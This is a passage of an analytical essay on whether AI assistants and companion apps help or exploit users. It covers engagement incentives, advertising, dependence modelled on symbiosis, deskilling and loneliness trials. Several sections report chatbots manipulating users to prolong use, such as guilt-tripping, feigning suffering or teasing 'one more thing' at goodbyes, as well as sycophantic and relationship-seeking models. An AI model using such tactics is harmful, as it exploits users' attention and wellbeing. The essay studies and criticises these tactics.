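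The model assumes a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The platform mistakenly treats what users do as evidence of what they want. A profit motive could make matters worse, but proof of good intentions would not show that heavy users are benefiting.

The model's assumption that the far-sighted self correctly predicts the value of a visit is too optimistic. It means that nobody keeps using a platform that leaves them worse off on average, so the relationship can reach the edge of mutualism but never become parasitic. Parasitism would require people to misjudge what they gain or find it hard to leave. The model was also designed for feeds, where the next video can start by itself. Someone using an assistant has to write the next message, which gives an impulse more time to pass, although an assistant that ends every reply with an offer to do more removes some of that effort.

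### A worked example

The following curve is an illustration and doesn't come from data. Suppose that the weekly net effect on a user who spends $e$ hours with an assistant is:

$$W(e)=10\,(1-\exp(-e/2))-e$$

The first part is the benefit, which levels off towards 10 because the user brings the most useful tasks first. The second part subtracts one unit for each hour, which the user could have spent sleeping or seeing friends. The provider in this example earns one unit per hour:

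| Hours per week | Net effect on the user | Provider's income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 12 | −2.0 | 12 |

Up to about 3.2 hours, both the user and the provider gain from more use. Beyond that, each additional hour still benefits the provider but reduces the user's net benefit, although the user remains better off than without the assistant until about 9.9 hours. At six hours, the relationship is still a mutualism, and a trial that compared users with non-users would correctly find that the assistant helps. But the trial would not show that the user could gain more from about half as much use. A provider that chose between versions by hours of use would not notice the 3.2-hour point either, because its income rises at the same rate before and after it.

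The provider's pricing can change how much use each side prefers. If the user paid half a unit per hour, their best amount of use would fall from 3.2 hours to 2.4. With a flat fee, it would stay at 3.2 hours, and a provider whose costs rise with use would have no direct reason to push for more, as long as the user renewed.

The peak also differs between people. Someone with far more useful work to hand over might have a net effect of $40\,(1-\exp(-e/8))-e$. The first minutes help this person as much as they help the other user, but the peak comes at about 12.9 hours. A limit of four hours a week would suit the other user, but this person would lose nearly two-fifths of the net benefit available at their peak.

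### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

The clearest experimental evidence that chatbots prolong use against people's wishes comes from companion apps, which companies market as friends or romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how these apps respond when users say goodbye. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. Among the most engaged users, the share was more than half.

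The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user saying goodbye 200 times to each of six popular apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the app before each farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". Across five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37.4%) used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Most often, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, it claimed that it would suffer or acted out holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used emotional manipulation.

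De Freitas and colleagues point out that the five apps earn more when people use them more, while Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no paid extras at the time. This fits a revenue explanation, but Flourish is only one app and has a different purpose from the others. Carrying ads does not predict the results well either, since Chai had ads and the lowest manipulation rate of the five, while Replika had no ads and manipulated users more than twice as often. Some popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai may also be possessive because their fans like them that way.

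To measure the effect on real people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie. Participants then sent a farewell and could either leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Jessie answered the farewell with a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the apps, chosen at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a more neutral goodbye, and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using such an app:

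| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Those who heard that Jessie had one more thing to say stayed out of curiosity, while some who received the other replies wrote back in anger. Among 250 people who sent at least one more message, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite even after Jessie had "grabbed" them. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. It raised curiosity but not expected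 enjoyment, much like the moreish content in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

The largest effect was about 80 extra seconds, which is hardly a serious harm, and the study did not measure wellbeing or follow users over weeks of such goodbyes. The more worrying result is that the most effective reply did not make people more inclined to quit. Users would probably turn against an app for begging them to stay, but not for hinting at a secret, so a provider that compared versions by engagement and cancellations would choose the hint.

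None of this shows what the apps' designers intended. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from instructions, training for engagement or an unplanned effect of training, and whether designers know how common they are. The cause matters because a company could quickly delete an instruction, but behaviour that came from training would be harder to remove.

### Targets for daily use and promises about time

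The evidence of what OpenAI was aiming for with ChatGPT is better than the evidence of how those aims affected users. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in *The New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used their technology. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure, and a higher daily return rate counted in favour of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

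In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating than the model it replaced. In October, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced unprecedented competition and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI has publicly said that time spent in ChatGPT is not its goal. In its August 2025 account of what it was optimising for, it wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states more firmly, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

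The 5% goal is compatible with both statements because it counts people, not minutes. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe a day counts as much as someone who talks to it for six hours. OpenAI had also said publicly in August that it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Its spokesperson described the aim to Hill and Valentino-DeVries as "healthy engagement".

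Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives this defence some support. In the model, the impulsive self can prolong a visit, but the far-sighted self decides whether to make one, so a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session. It is still weak evidence, because the user will return for any expected gain above zero. And if people open ChatGPT out of habit, the impulsive self makes that decision too.

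More frequent visits can also take a user past the point where use stops helping. In the worked example, someone who chats for an hour on three days a week gets a net benefit of about 4.8. If a new version brings them back for an hour every day, the provider gains four visits a week, while the user's net benefit falls to about 2.7. But a company can also raise daily use by attracting new people or by making the product more useful to those who rarely open it. The memo is evidence that OpenAI wanted more daily use. It doesn't show that OpenAI wanted to keep people who would have been better off leaving, or how the goal affected anyone.

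Meta's developers openly tuned their AI characters for engagement. Anthropic announced in a Super Bowl commercial that Claude would remain free of ads, as Axios notes. Having no ads removes one reason to seek attention, but a company can still gain from usage fees and from habits that lead people to renew their subscriptions.

### Ads in ChatGPT by December 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertising a "last resort" for financing, according to Heise's *OpenAI announces advertising in ChatGPT*. In January 2026, the company announced a test of ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on the free plan and the $8 Go plan. According to PPC Land (2026), Microsoft and Google were already earning billions from ad placements that use AI.

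By the end of August, OpenAI was earning ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and by October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used its ad service, which had reached 89 countries. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a peak that may not last. Ads remain a small part of OpenAI's income, as it expects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026. But the company is under more pressure than that share suggests, because it has to justify an $852 billion valuation before an expected public offering, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026).

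OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system picks the ads and another writes the replies. This should stop a hotel chain from buying a place in someone's travel advice. It does not determine how OpenAI chooses between versions of the assistant, and a version that people use more gives the ad system more chances to show ads.

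OpenAI also tries to keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's ad policies list grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship as examples of personal vulnerability. If the filters work, the company earns little or no ad money when a lonely person talks to ChatGPT all night. That removes the ad incentive to prolong use where it might do the most damage, although the person still counts as a daily user.

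OpenAI has already loosened some of the limits. In January, it ruled out ads near topics such as health, mental health and politics, and its early policies restricted most sensitive products. By August, it was accepting some health and finance ads, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. It had also changed its ad rules four times since March. This did not necessarily break the January promise, because an ad for a health product need not appear in a conversation about someone's illness. It does lend some weight to the argument in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* that such limits are unlikely to last, because technology companies have so often put advertising income first. The promise about time spent is harder to track. OpenAI's August announcement repeats the commitments on answers and privacy but doesn't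 mention time. However, it also refers to the ad principles as a whole, so the omission is not evidence that the company has dropped the promise.

The published evidence on how ads affect users comes from OpenAI itself. In March, OpenAI reported no impact on its measures of consumer trust, and in August it wrote that trust and overall experience remained strong. These results suggest that ads haven't driven people away, but they don't show whether people are better off, because people may also trust a chatbot that flatters them.

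Users may also find it harder to tell ads from answers. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which the company began testing in September. With these, someone who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business pays for. The agent's replies are advertising, and the business gains if the user buys, whether or not the product suits them.

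## How dependence changes what a user loses by leaving

A person may miss an assistant because it gives them a lot, or because using it has made them less able to manage alone. Being unable to do without it is therefore not reliable evidence of its quality, though people often treat it that way. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of overuse, nobody keeps returning to a product that harms them on average, because users lose nothing by leaving. Dependent users do lose something by leaving, and in biology a host can come to depend even on a partner that began as a disease.

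### The amoebae that came to need an infection

In 1972, the biologist Kwang Jeon described amoebae in his laboratory that had become infected with rod-shaped bacteria. At first the bacteria killed many of their hosts. The survivors were small, grew slowly and coped badly with starvation. Jeon kept the infected amoebae for five years without selecting for partnership. By the end they were growing normally, although they carried as many bacteria as before.

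Jeon swapped nuclei between the infected amoebae and the ancestral kind to find out whether the amoebae had changed too or the bacteria had simply become milder. According to *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, a nucleus from the infected line could no longer survive without the bacteria. In later infections, amoebae became dependent on the bacteria within 18 months, or about 200 generations.

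It is unclear exactly what the amoebae need from the bacteria. Infected amoebae stop using their normal gene for an essential enzyme and make the enzyme from a second gene instead. For years it looked as if the bacteria supplied it.

The damage from losing the bacteria can also become permanent. Lorch and Jeon (1980), in *Resuscitation of amebae deprived of essential symbiotes*, removed the bacteria by keeping infected amoebae at 26.5 °C. Injecting new bacteria early on revived the amoebae, but it no longer worked once they had been without bacteria for a long time.

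After five years, the amoebae infected with these bacteria had only returned to normal growth, and nothing suggests that they ever did better than they would have uninfected. Yet the bacteria seem as valuable as a partner can be if we judge them by what happens when they disappear.

### Taking a partner away and never having had one

De Mazancourt and colleagues use Jeon's amoebae to illustrate the difference between removing a partner and never having had it. An organism's loss when its partner is removed (the proximate response) equals the partner's lasting benefit (the ultimate response) plus the loss due to evolved dependence.

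The same sum works for a person, with learning and habit in place of evolution. Let $P_{\text{with}}$ be how well someone does with an assistant, $P_{\text{after}}$ how well they do just after giving it up, and $P_{\text{never}}$ how well they would do if they had never used it:

$$P_{\text{with}}-P_{\text{after}}=(P_{\text{with}}-P_{\text{never}})+(P_{\text{never}}-P_{\text{after}})$$

The left side is what a removal test measures. On the right, the first bracket is the real benefit and the second is dependence. The scores below are invented:

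| User | With the assistant | Never had it | Just after quitting | Loss on removal | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped, not dependent | 75 | 60 | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Helped and dependent | 75 | 60 | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| Dependent, like the amoebae | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Harmed and dependent | 55 | 60 | 40 | 15 | −5 |

A removal test compares how well off a user is with the assistant to their outside option, which is how well off they would be after leaving. Dependence lowers the outside option, so the test overstates the assistant's benefit by the size of that drop. It therefore gives the same result, 15, for a user whom the assistant helps and for one whom it harms.

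Organisms can become dependent on a partner when they stop doing something the partner already does. Females of one parasitic wasp cannot produce mature eggs without *Wolbachia*, bacteria that live inside their cells. De Mazancourt and colleagues cite the suggestion that the bacteria already made something the eggs needed, so wasps that stopped making it saved effort. Someone who stops composing formal letters because an assistant does it well also saves effort, and may not notice any loss until the assistant is gone.

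Biologists can sometimes estimate the ultimate response by comparing populations with different histories. In field gentian, a wildflower, some populations used to grazing or mowing produce more seed after being grazed or cut than when left alone, so removing the animals would seem to hurt them. Populations without that history don't respond this way. When Järemo and colleagues compared populations that had evolved with and without grazers, they found no evidence that grazers benefited or harmed the plant in the long run. A similar comparison of people who use assistants with people who don't would be less reliable, because the two groups probably differed before one of them started using assistants.

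Researchers can also remove a fast-evolving organism's partner and wait for the organism to readapt. People can relearn a skill far faster than a species can evolve one, so a user's performance several months after quitting should be a better guide to the baseline than their performance the next day. It would still differ from the baseline if some of the loss were permanent, as it was for the amoebae, or if the assistant had taught the user something lasting.

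### How dependence keeps a harmed user from leaving

De Mazancourt and colleagues warn that the burdens of a partnership may grow once a species can no longer leave it. The same could happen with an assistant. In the example of weekly hours, a user who could return to the baseline would quit at about 9.9 hours. If quitting leaves the user 3 units below the baseline, they do better to stay until their net effect reaches −3, at about 13.0 hours. Each further unit lost by leaving raises the quitting point by about one hour, which in the example brings the provider one more unit of income.

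At 12 hours, this user is 2 units below the baseline but would lose another unit by quitting. Researchers who took the assistant away for a short trial would therefore conclude that it helps. The provider doesn't have to plan this. If it keeps the versions that people stay with, it will keep some because they are useful and others because they make leaving harder.

The example assumes that the loss from leaving never ends. Suppose instead that a user who quits loses 3 units a week for eight weeks and then returns to the baseline. The total loss is 24 units, while a user who stays at 12 hours a week loses 2 units every week. After 12 weeks both have lost the same amount, and from then on the one who quit is ahead. A user who judges by the first two weeks will probably start using the assistant again.

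Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, model what happens to partners that are already unable to live apart. They write the host's fitness as:

$$W_H=e^{\alpha s+\delta h}$$

Here $s$ is positive if the smaller partner, the symbiont, provides for the host and negative if it exploits the host, while $h$ is the host's own ability to extract resources from the symbiont. The constants $\alpha$ and $\delta$ set how much each step affects fitness. If both are 0.01, a symbiont that has moved 20 steps towards exploitation reduces the host's fitness by about 18%. If the host has also moved 20 steps in its own favour, its fitness returns to its starting value of 1.

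Lynch and colleagues find that evolution usually favours exploitation by the symbiont, and that the host's countermeasures often end in a stalemate that leaves the host no better off than before. Users might similarly learn to ignore an assistant's flattery and offers to do more, and end up benefiting about as much as they did before either appeared. But the model covers only partners that would die apart, and few users depend on an assistant that much.

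### Practice with an assistant, tests without one

Experiments on learning can supply the baseline that a removal test lacks. Typically, one group practises with AI, another practises without it, and then both work without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in high-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to a chatbot did better during practice than students without AI, but worse when they later worked unaided. An AI tutor that gave more structured help largely prevented this harm.

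The gap between two such groups when both work alone directly measures dependence. But these students were still learning a skill, not losing one, and the chatbot had probably done some of the work that would have taught them. The same distinction applies to an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which programmers given AI ended up with a weaker grasp of an unfamiliar software library.

People may also become less willing to persist. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants worked through 12 problems of increasing difficulty, with or without AI, and then three more without it. The AI group solved more of the first 12 than the control group and skipped fewer, but solved fewer of the last three and skipped more. The difference on the last three may be exaggerated, because more people seem to have dropped out of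 the control group, and they could have been the ones who were struggling.

How well people do after losing an AI assistant seems to depend more on how they used its help than on how often they asked for it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated assistant. They asked for help more often when requests were cheaper, and those who asked for help did worse once the assistant was gone. Weaker players may have asked more, which would partly explain the worse results. But in the researchers' statistical model, later skill depended more on how much reasoning people had still done themselves than on how many requests they had made.

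This suggests that designers could reduce the problem without removing the assistant. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues for helping people judge whether they are leaving themselves enough practice. It also notes that assistants that hold back answers or ask guiding questions can prevent losses of skill, but have not yet been shown to leave people more skilled than working without AI does.

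The most discussed evidence that experts lose skills they already have comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at several centres before and after they began using AI that helps spot growths called adenomas. In procedures done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections. There were only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per procedure also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become worse at finding them.

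*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that handing over a task may be reasonable each time, even though doing so repeatedly erodes the skill. In principle, the remedy is simply to resume practising. So far there is good evidence that people who rely on AI while learning do worse immediately afterwards, but little evidence of how long the effect lasts or whether practice reverses it.

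### Why careful users may start to delegate

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) offers a theory of how people come to rely on AI without checking it, and describes five strategies they use. The most careful users accept a conclusion only after working out the reasons for themselves. Others develop ideas jointly with the assistant, check its drafts before using them, or check only when the stakes are high. The least careful, called delegating users, accept whatever it produces unless an error becomes obvious.

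Users move between these strategies as they gain experience:

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,z_t,h_t,\omega)$$

The next strategy, $s_{t+1}$, depends on the current one, recent signals $z_t$, the history of use $h_t$ and the type of user $\omega$. The signals are how competent the assistant seems, how noticeable its errors are and how much effort checking takes.

Delegation can reinforce itself because only the errors users notice can put them off. Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers are wrong and checking always reveals the error. A user who checks half the answers finds errors in 5% of all answers. If the user then checks only one answer in ten, that rate falls to 1%, so the assistant seems to make a fifth as many errors although it hasn't changed. Hila calls the result "throughput lock-in" and expects it mainly in trusting users who care most about how much they produce. Users who want to understand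 the answers, or who are suspicious from the start, are more likely to settle into checking what matters.

Other people's choices can also draw careful users into dependence. Hila treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. If two translators compete for work and both check the AI's drafts, each gets 3 units of benefit. If only one checks, the other works faster and gets 5, while the one who checks gets nothing. If neither checks, clients lose confidence in both and each gets 1. Each translator gains by not checking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3.

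Delegation can even become more attractive as the work gets worse. Hila writes the value of delegating, when $n$ people do it, as:

$$U(n)=\frac{P(n)}{C}+rn$$

Here $P$ is the quality of the results, $C$ is the effort they take, and $r$ is the advantage of working the way others do. For simplicity, $n$ is the share of people who delegate. If $C$ is 2, $r$ is 3, and quality drops from 10 to 6 as $n$ rises from 0 to 1, the value of delegating rises from 5 to 6. The formula leaves out the value of checking, which is also needed to determine whether anyone is trapped.

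*The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* models a similar trap, in which a larger species captures and exploits a smaller one. The captive may reproduce faster inside its host than outside, where it would have to spend resources on avoiding capture, but it would do better still if the host did not exist. Whether delegation helps the translators also depends on the comparison. If one starts checking alone, that translator's payoff falls from 1 to 0, so delegation seems to help, yet both would gain if they both checked. A trial that takes an assistant away from a few people while their competitors keep it cannot detect this kind of loss.

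Hila's theoretical model assumes its payoffs and does not show that most workplaces resemble a prisoner's dilemma. A client who can spot a bad translation, for example, will pay more for a good one, which gives translators a reason to check the assistant's work. The model also matters less for tasks on which assistants rarely make mistakes, where checking may be a waste of time.

### The protests over GPT-4o

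Some users depend on an assistant emotionally. Protests led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, and some users prepared to move their AI partners elsewhere before the model's final removal. Both reactions are good evidence of attachment.

Users' protests at losing GPT-4o are much weaker evidence of harm. People also grieve when a good doctor retires or a close friend moves away. The distress shows that the outside option was worse than keeping the model, but not how these users would have fared if they had never used it. A lonely person might have been lonelier without GPT-4o, or might have made friends in the evenings they spent talking to it. The protesters were also not a random sample, because users who felt relieved or indifferent had less reason to post.

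How these users fared later would be more informative. If they felt worse for a month but then slept better and saw other people more than they had before leaving, much of the distress was probably a temporary effect of leaving. If they were still worse off a year later, they may have been benefiting from the model, or the attachment may have done lasting damage. Trials that measure loneliness and wellbeing are better suited than protests to distinguishing between these explanations.

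The episode also shows that dependence can hurt users even when the provider is not exploiting them. OpenAI withdrew the model against the wishes of the users most attached to it. If OpenAI had wanted only to retain those users, it would have had reason to keep the model.

### When dependence is a good bargain

Depending on something useful is often sensible. *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) compared 106 partnerships between hosts and bacteria. Hosts suffered most from losing their bacteria when the bacteria supplied nutrients and passed from parent to offspring. The most dependent hosts were therefore often those whose bacteria benefited them, although part of the harm from losing them may have come from evolved dependence.

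For a user, the bargain depends on how often the assistant will be missing and how much that will hurt. Let $B$ be the weekly benefit over the baseline while the assistant is available, $D$ the weekly loss below the baseline when it isn't, and $q$ the share of weeks without it. The user comes out ahead as long as:

$$q<\frac{B}{B+D}$$

If the assistant provides a benefit of 4.8 units, the most the user in the hours example could get, and its absence causes a loss of 3, it could be unavailable for three weeks in five and still be worth having. But if its absence could cause a loss of 500 units, as it might for a surgeon or pilot in an emergency, the user benefits overall only if it is unavailable less than 1% of the time. Such people have good reason to keep practising a skill they seldom need.

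*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that a person working with AI is often more capable than before, but that there is still limited evidence that using AI makes people less capable when they work without it. Research on earlier technologies mostly points against such a loss. Even if some skills fade, people may reasonably let them go and spend the time on something they value more.

The bargain is less safe if the provider can change its terms once the user depends on the assistant. A user who gains 4.8 units and would lose 3 by quitting might put up with higher prices or worse service until the changes had left them 7.8 units worse off than under the original terms. Competition limits this if the user depends on assistants in general. Several companies can help someone who can no longer write a formal letter. Someone attached to a particular companion, or whose assistant holds years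 of memories that they can't take elsewhere, has much less room to bargain.

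## What trials and usage studies show about benefit and harm

To find out whether an assistant helps or harms its users overall, researchers have to compare people who use it with similar people who don't. Most chatbot trials instead compare two versions of a chatbot. They can show that one design is worse than another, but even the worse design might be better for people than no chatbot. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), which proposes ways to measure whether AI improves people's lives, notes that little research compares using a chatbot with not using one.

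### Using AI compared with going without it

Three trials come closest to the comparison that the continuum requires. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave some students access to the wellness app Flourish and put others on a waiting list. Flourish was the app that never used emotional manipulation in De Freitas and colleagues' study of goodbyes. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks and compared them with users who gave it up for one day.

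The table gives some effects in standard deviations (SD), which express a change relative to how much people normally differ. An improvement of 0.10 SD would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile.

| Trial | People and length | Loneliness | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cachia and colleagues: Flourish or waiting list | 486 students, six weeks | Fell slightly faster with the app (standardised coefficient −0.03) | More positive feelings (0.33 SD at week six); no effect on depression or anxiety |
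| Guingrich and Graziano: Replika or word games | 183 adults, three weeks | No significant difference | No significant difference in social health |
| Zhao and colleagues: 14 days or one day without AI | 625 ChatGPT users, two weeks | 0.10 SD lower without AI | More contact in person (0.18 SD); no effect on emotional state |

The Flourish result is encouraging, but some of its authors have a financial interest in the app. Two work for the company that makes it, and De Freitas, who also led the study of goodbyes, advises the company and owns shares in it. Students on a waiting list also know that they are missing out, so some of the benefit may come from the attention rather than the app. Nothing in the design stopped these students from talking to ChatGPT, so they may not have gone without AI.

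*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a smaller trial, also reports a benefit. People's distress showed a sustained fall after a single session with a chatbot built to help them rethink their beliefs about a breakup, compared with people who only answered questionnaires. A single session doesn't test the effects of an ongoing relationship with a chatbot, but the trial shows that a chatbot can help someone who doesn't keep coming back.

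The Replika trial was too small to settle much. Only 155 people finished it, and a simple comparison between two halves of that sample would miss an effect of 0.3 SD more often than not. It did show that perceived and measured benefits can differ widely. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships, but they scored no better than other users on a social health questionnaire. Users also didn't seem to form a strong habit of using Replika. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot at a follow-up four weeks later.

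An earlier week-long study led by De Freitas, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), found that people felt less lonely after each day's chat than before it, with an average drop of 7.6 points from 36.6. This immediate relief has some value, but it doesn't show that people become less lonely in general. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week in the control group. The researchers thought this might be because people found the daily check-ins caring.

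The ChatGPT trial is the most informative of these because it studied ordinary use of a general assistant. Every participant used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84% used it most often for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services during the weeks without AI. People who gave up AI felt better supported and met more people, and they spent about as much time working as the control group. Some wrote that they had asked relatives or colleagues for things they would normally ask an assistant for, such as recipes.

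Because a removal test overstates the benefit to dependent users, the assistant's effect compared with never having used it may be worse than this trial suggests. For example, suppose quitting made users 0.10 SD less lonely overall, even though their dependence made them 0.05 SD lonelier when they quit. Using the assistant would then have made them 0.15 SD lonelier than if they had never started.

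The trial may also overstate the benefit of giving up AI. Doing so may bring a temporary lift if people treat it as a fresh start, and participants who earned $80 for two weeks without AI may have been inclined to say it did them good. The control group earned less than $6 for its one day. More of its members dropped out (26%, against 14%), but estimates that adjusted for this were similar. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the trial, at 0.16 SD. By then people could use AI again, but those who had given it up reported using it less than the control group did.

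Zhao and colleagues also measured little of what most participants used ChatGPT for. They recorded how long people worked but not how much they got done. They admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who valued it most. Many participants may have wanted the payment because they expected to miss AI. Someone might reasonably accept being a little lonelier in return for much easier work. The trial is good evidence of one harm from using AI, but it doesn't show that the net effect was negative.

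Using Flourish reduced loneliness, and so did giving up ChatGPT. These results can both be true because Flourish suggests activities such as complimenting someone, while ChatGPT answers questions that might otherwise have started a conversation with someone. This difference doesn't depend on whether a product is sold as a companion or an assistant. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30, and found people using Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as a confidant.

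### Comparing one assistant with another

The best-known trial of ChatGPT and loneliness had no comparison group that went without AI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The 981 people who finished were slightly less lonely at the end than at the start and socialised slightly less. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, say that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

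At equal amounts of use, people with either voice were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people with text. But the version people were given also affected how long they talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Comparing people who used each version for six minutes a day therefore compares typical users of the expressive voice with unusually keen users of text, which weakens the protection that random assignment normally gives against such differences.

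Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether an assistant that tries to befriend its users makes them want it more while they enjoy it less. Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience "liking" and the urge to repeat it "wanting". People usually want what they like, but they can also want something without liking it, as happens in some addictions.

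The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, that they could add or subtract to make the model more or less relationship-seeking. They used it to produce five versions. The warmest joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half discussed personal matters and the rest politics.

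In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, because ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the distant ones. But sadness at the end of conversations, which the researchers used as a sign of wanting, averaged six points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster with them over the month. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

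For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues call this a sign of dependency forming, but they sorted people into four groups by whether each measure rose or fell, and ordinary fluctuations would put some people in this group. The difference between the randomly assigned versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, about one more showed the pattern. When the relationship-seeking style was combined with personal topics, it was about one more in every 11.

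None of this made people measurably worse off. The effects of the relationship-seeking and distant versions on emotional health differed by no more than about 0.05 SD, and their effects on social health did not differ significantly. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 SD). To see whether that was a harm or a missed benefit, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the AI only once. Compared with that single chat, a month of personal conversations made no difference, while a month of political ones seemed to help. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one chat or a month of them, so the one-chat group is only a rough substitute for a group without AI.

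In the trial, attachment and appeal both peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, half the maximum, which suggests how far a provider might push friendliness. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was increasing, with the typical 2025 model at a little over a quarter of the maximum. A provider that chose versions by early ratings would have reason to increase it further, even though those ratings overstate how much people will enjoy the assistant a month later.

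Sycophantic AI may also make people less satisfied with their social lives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks. The trial had 1,364 participants, including a group without AI. Those with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version (a difference of 0.20 SD). They still spent as much time with other people as before.

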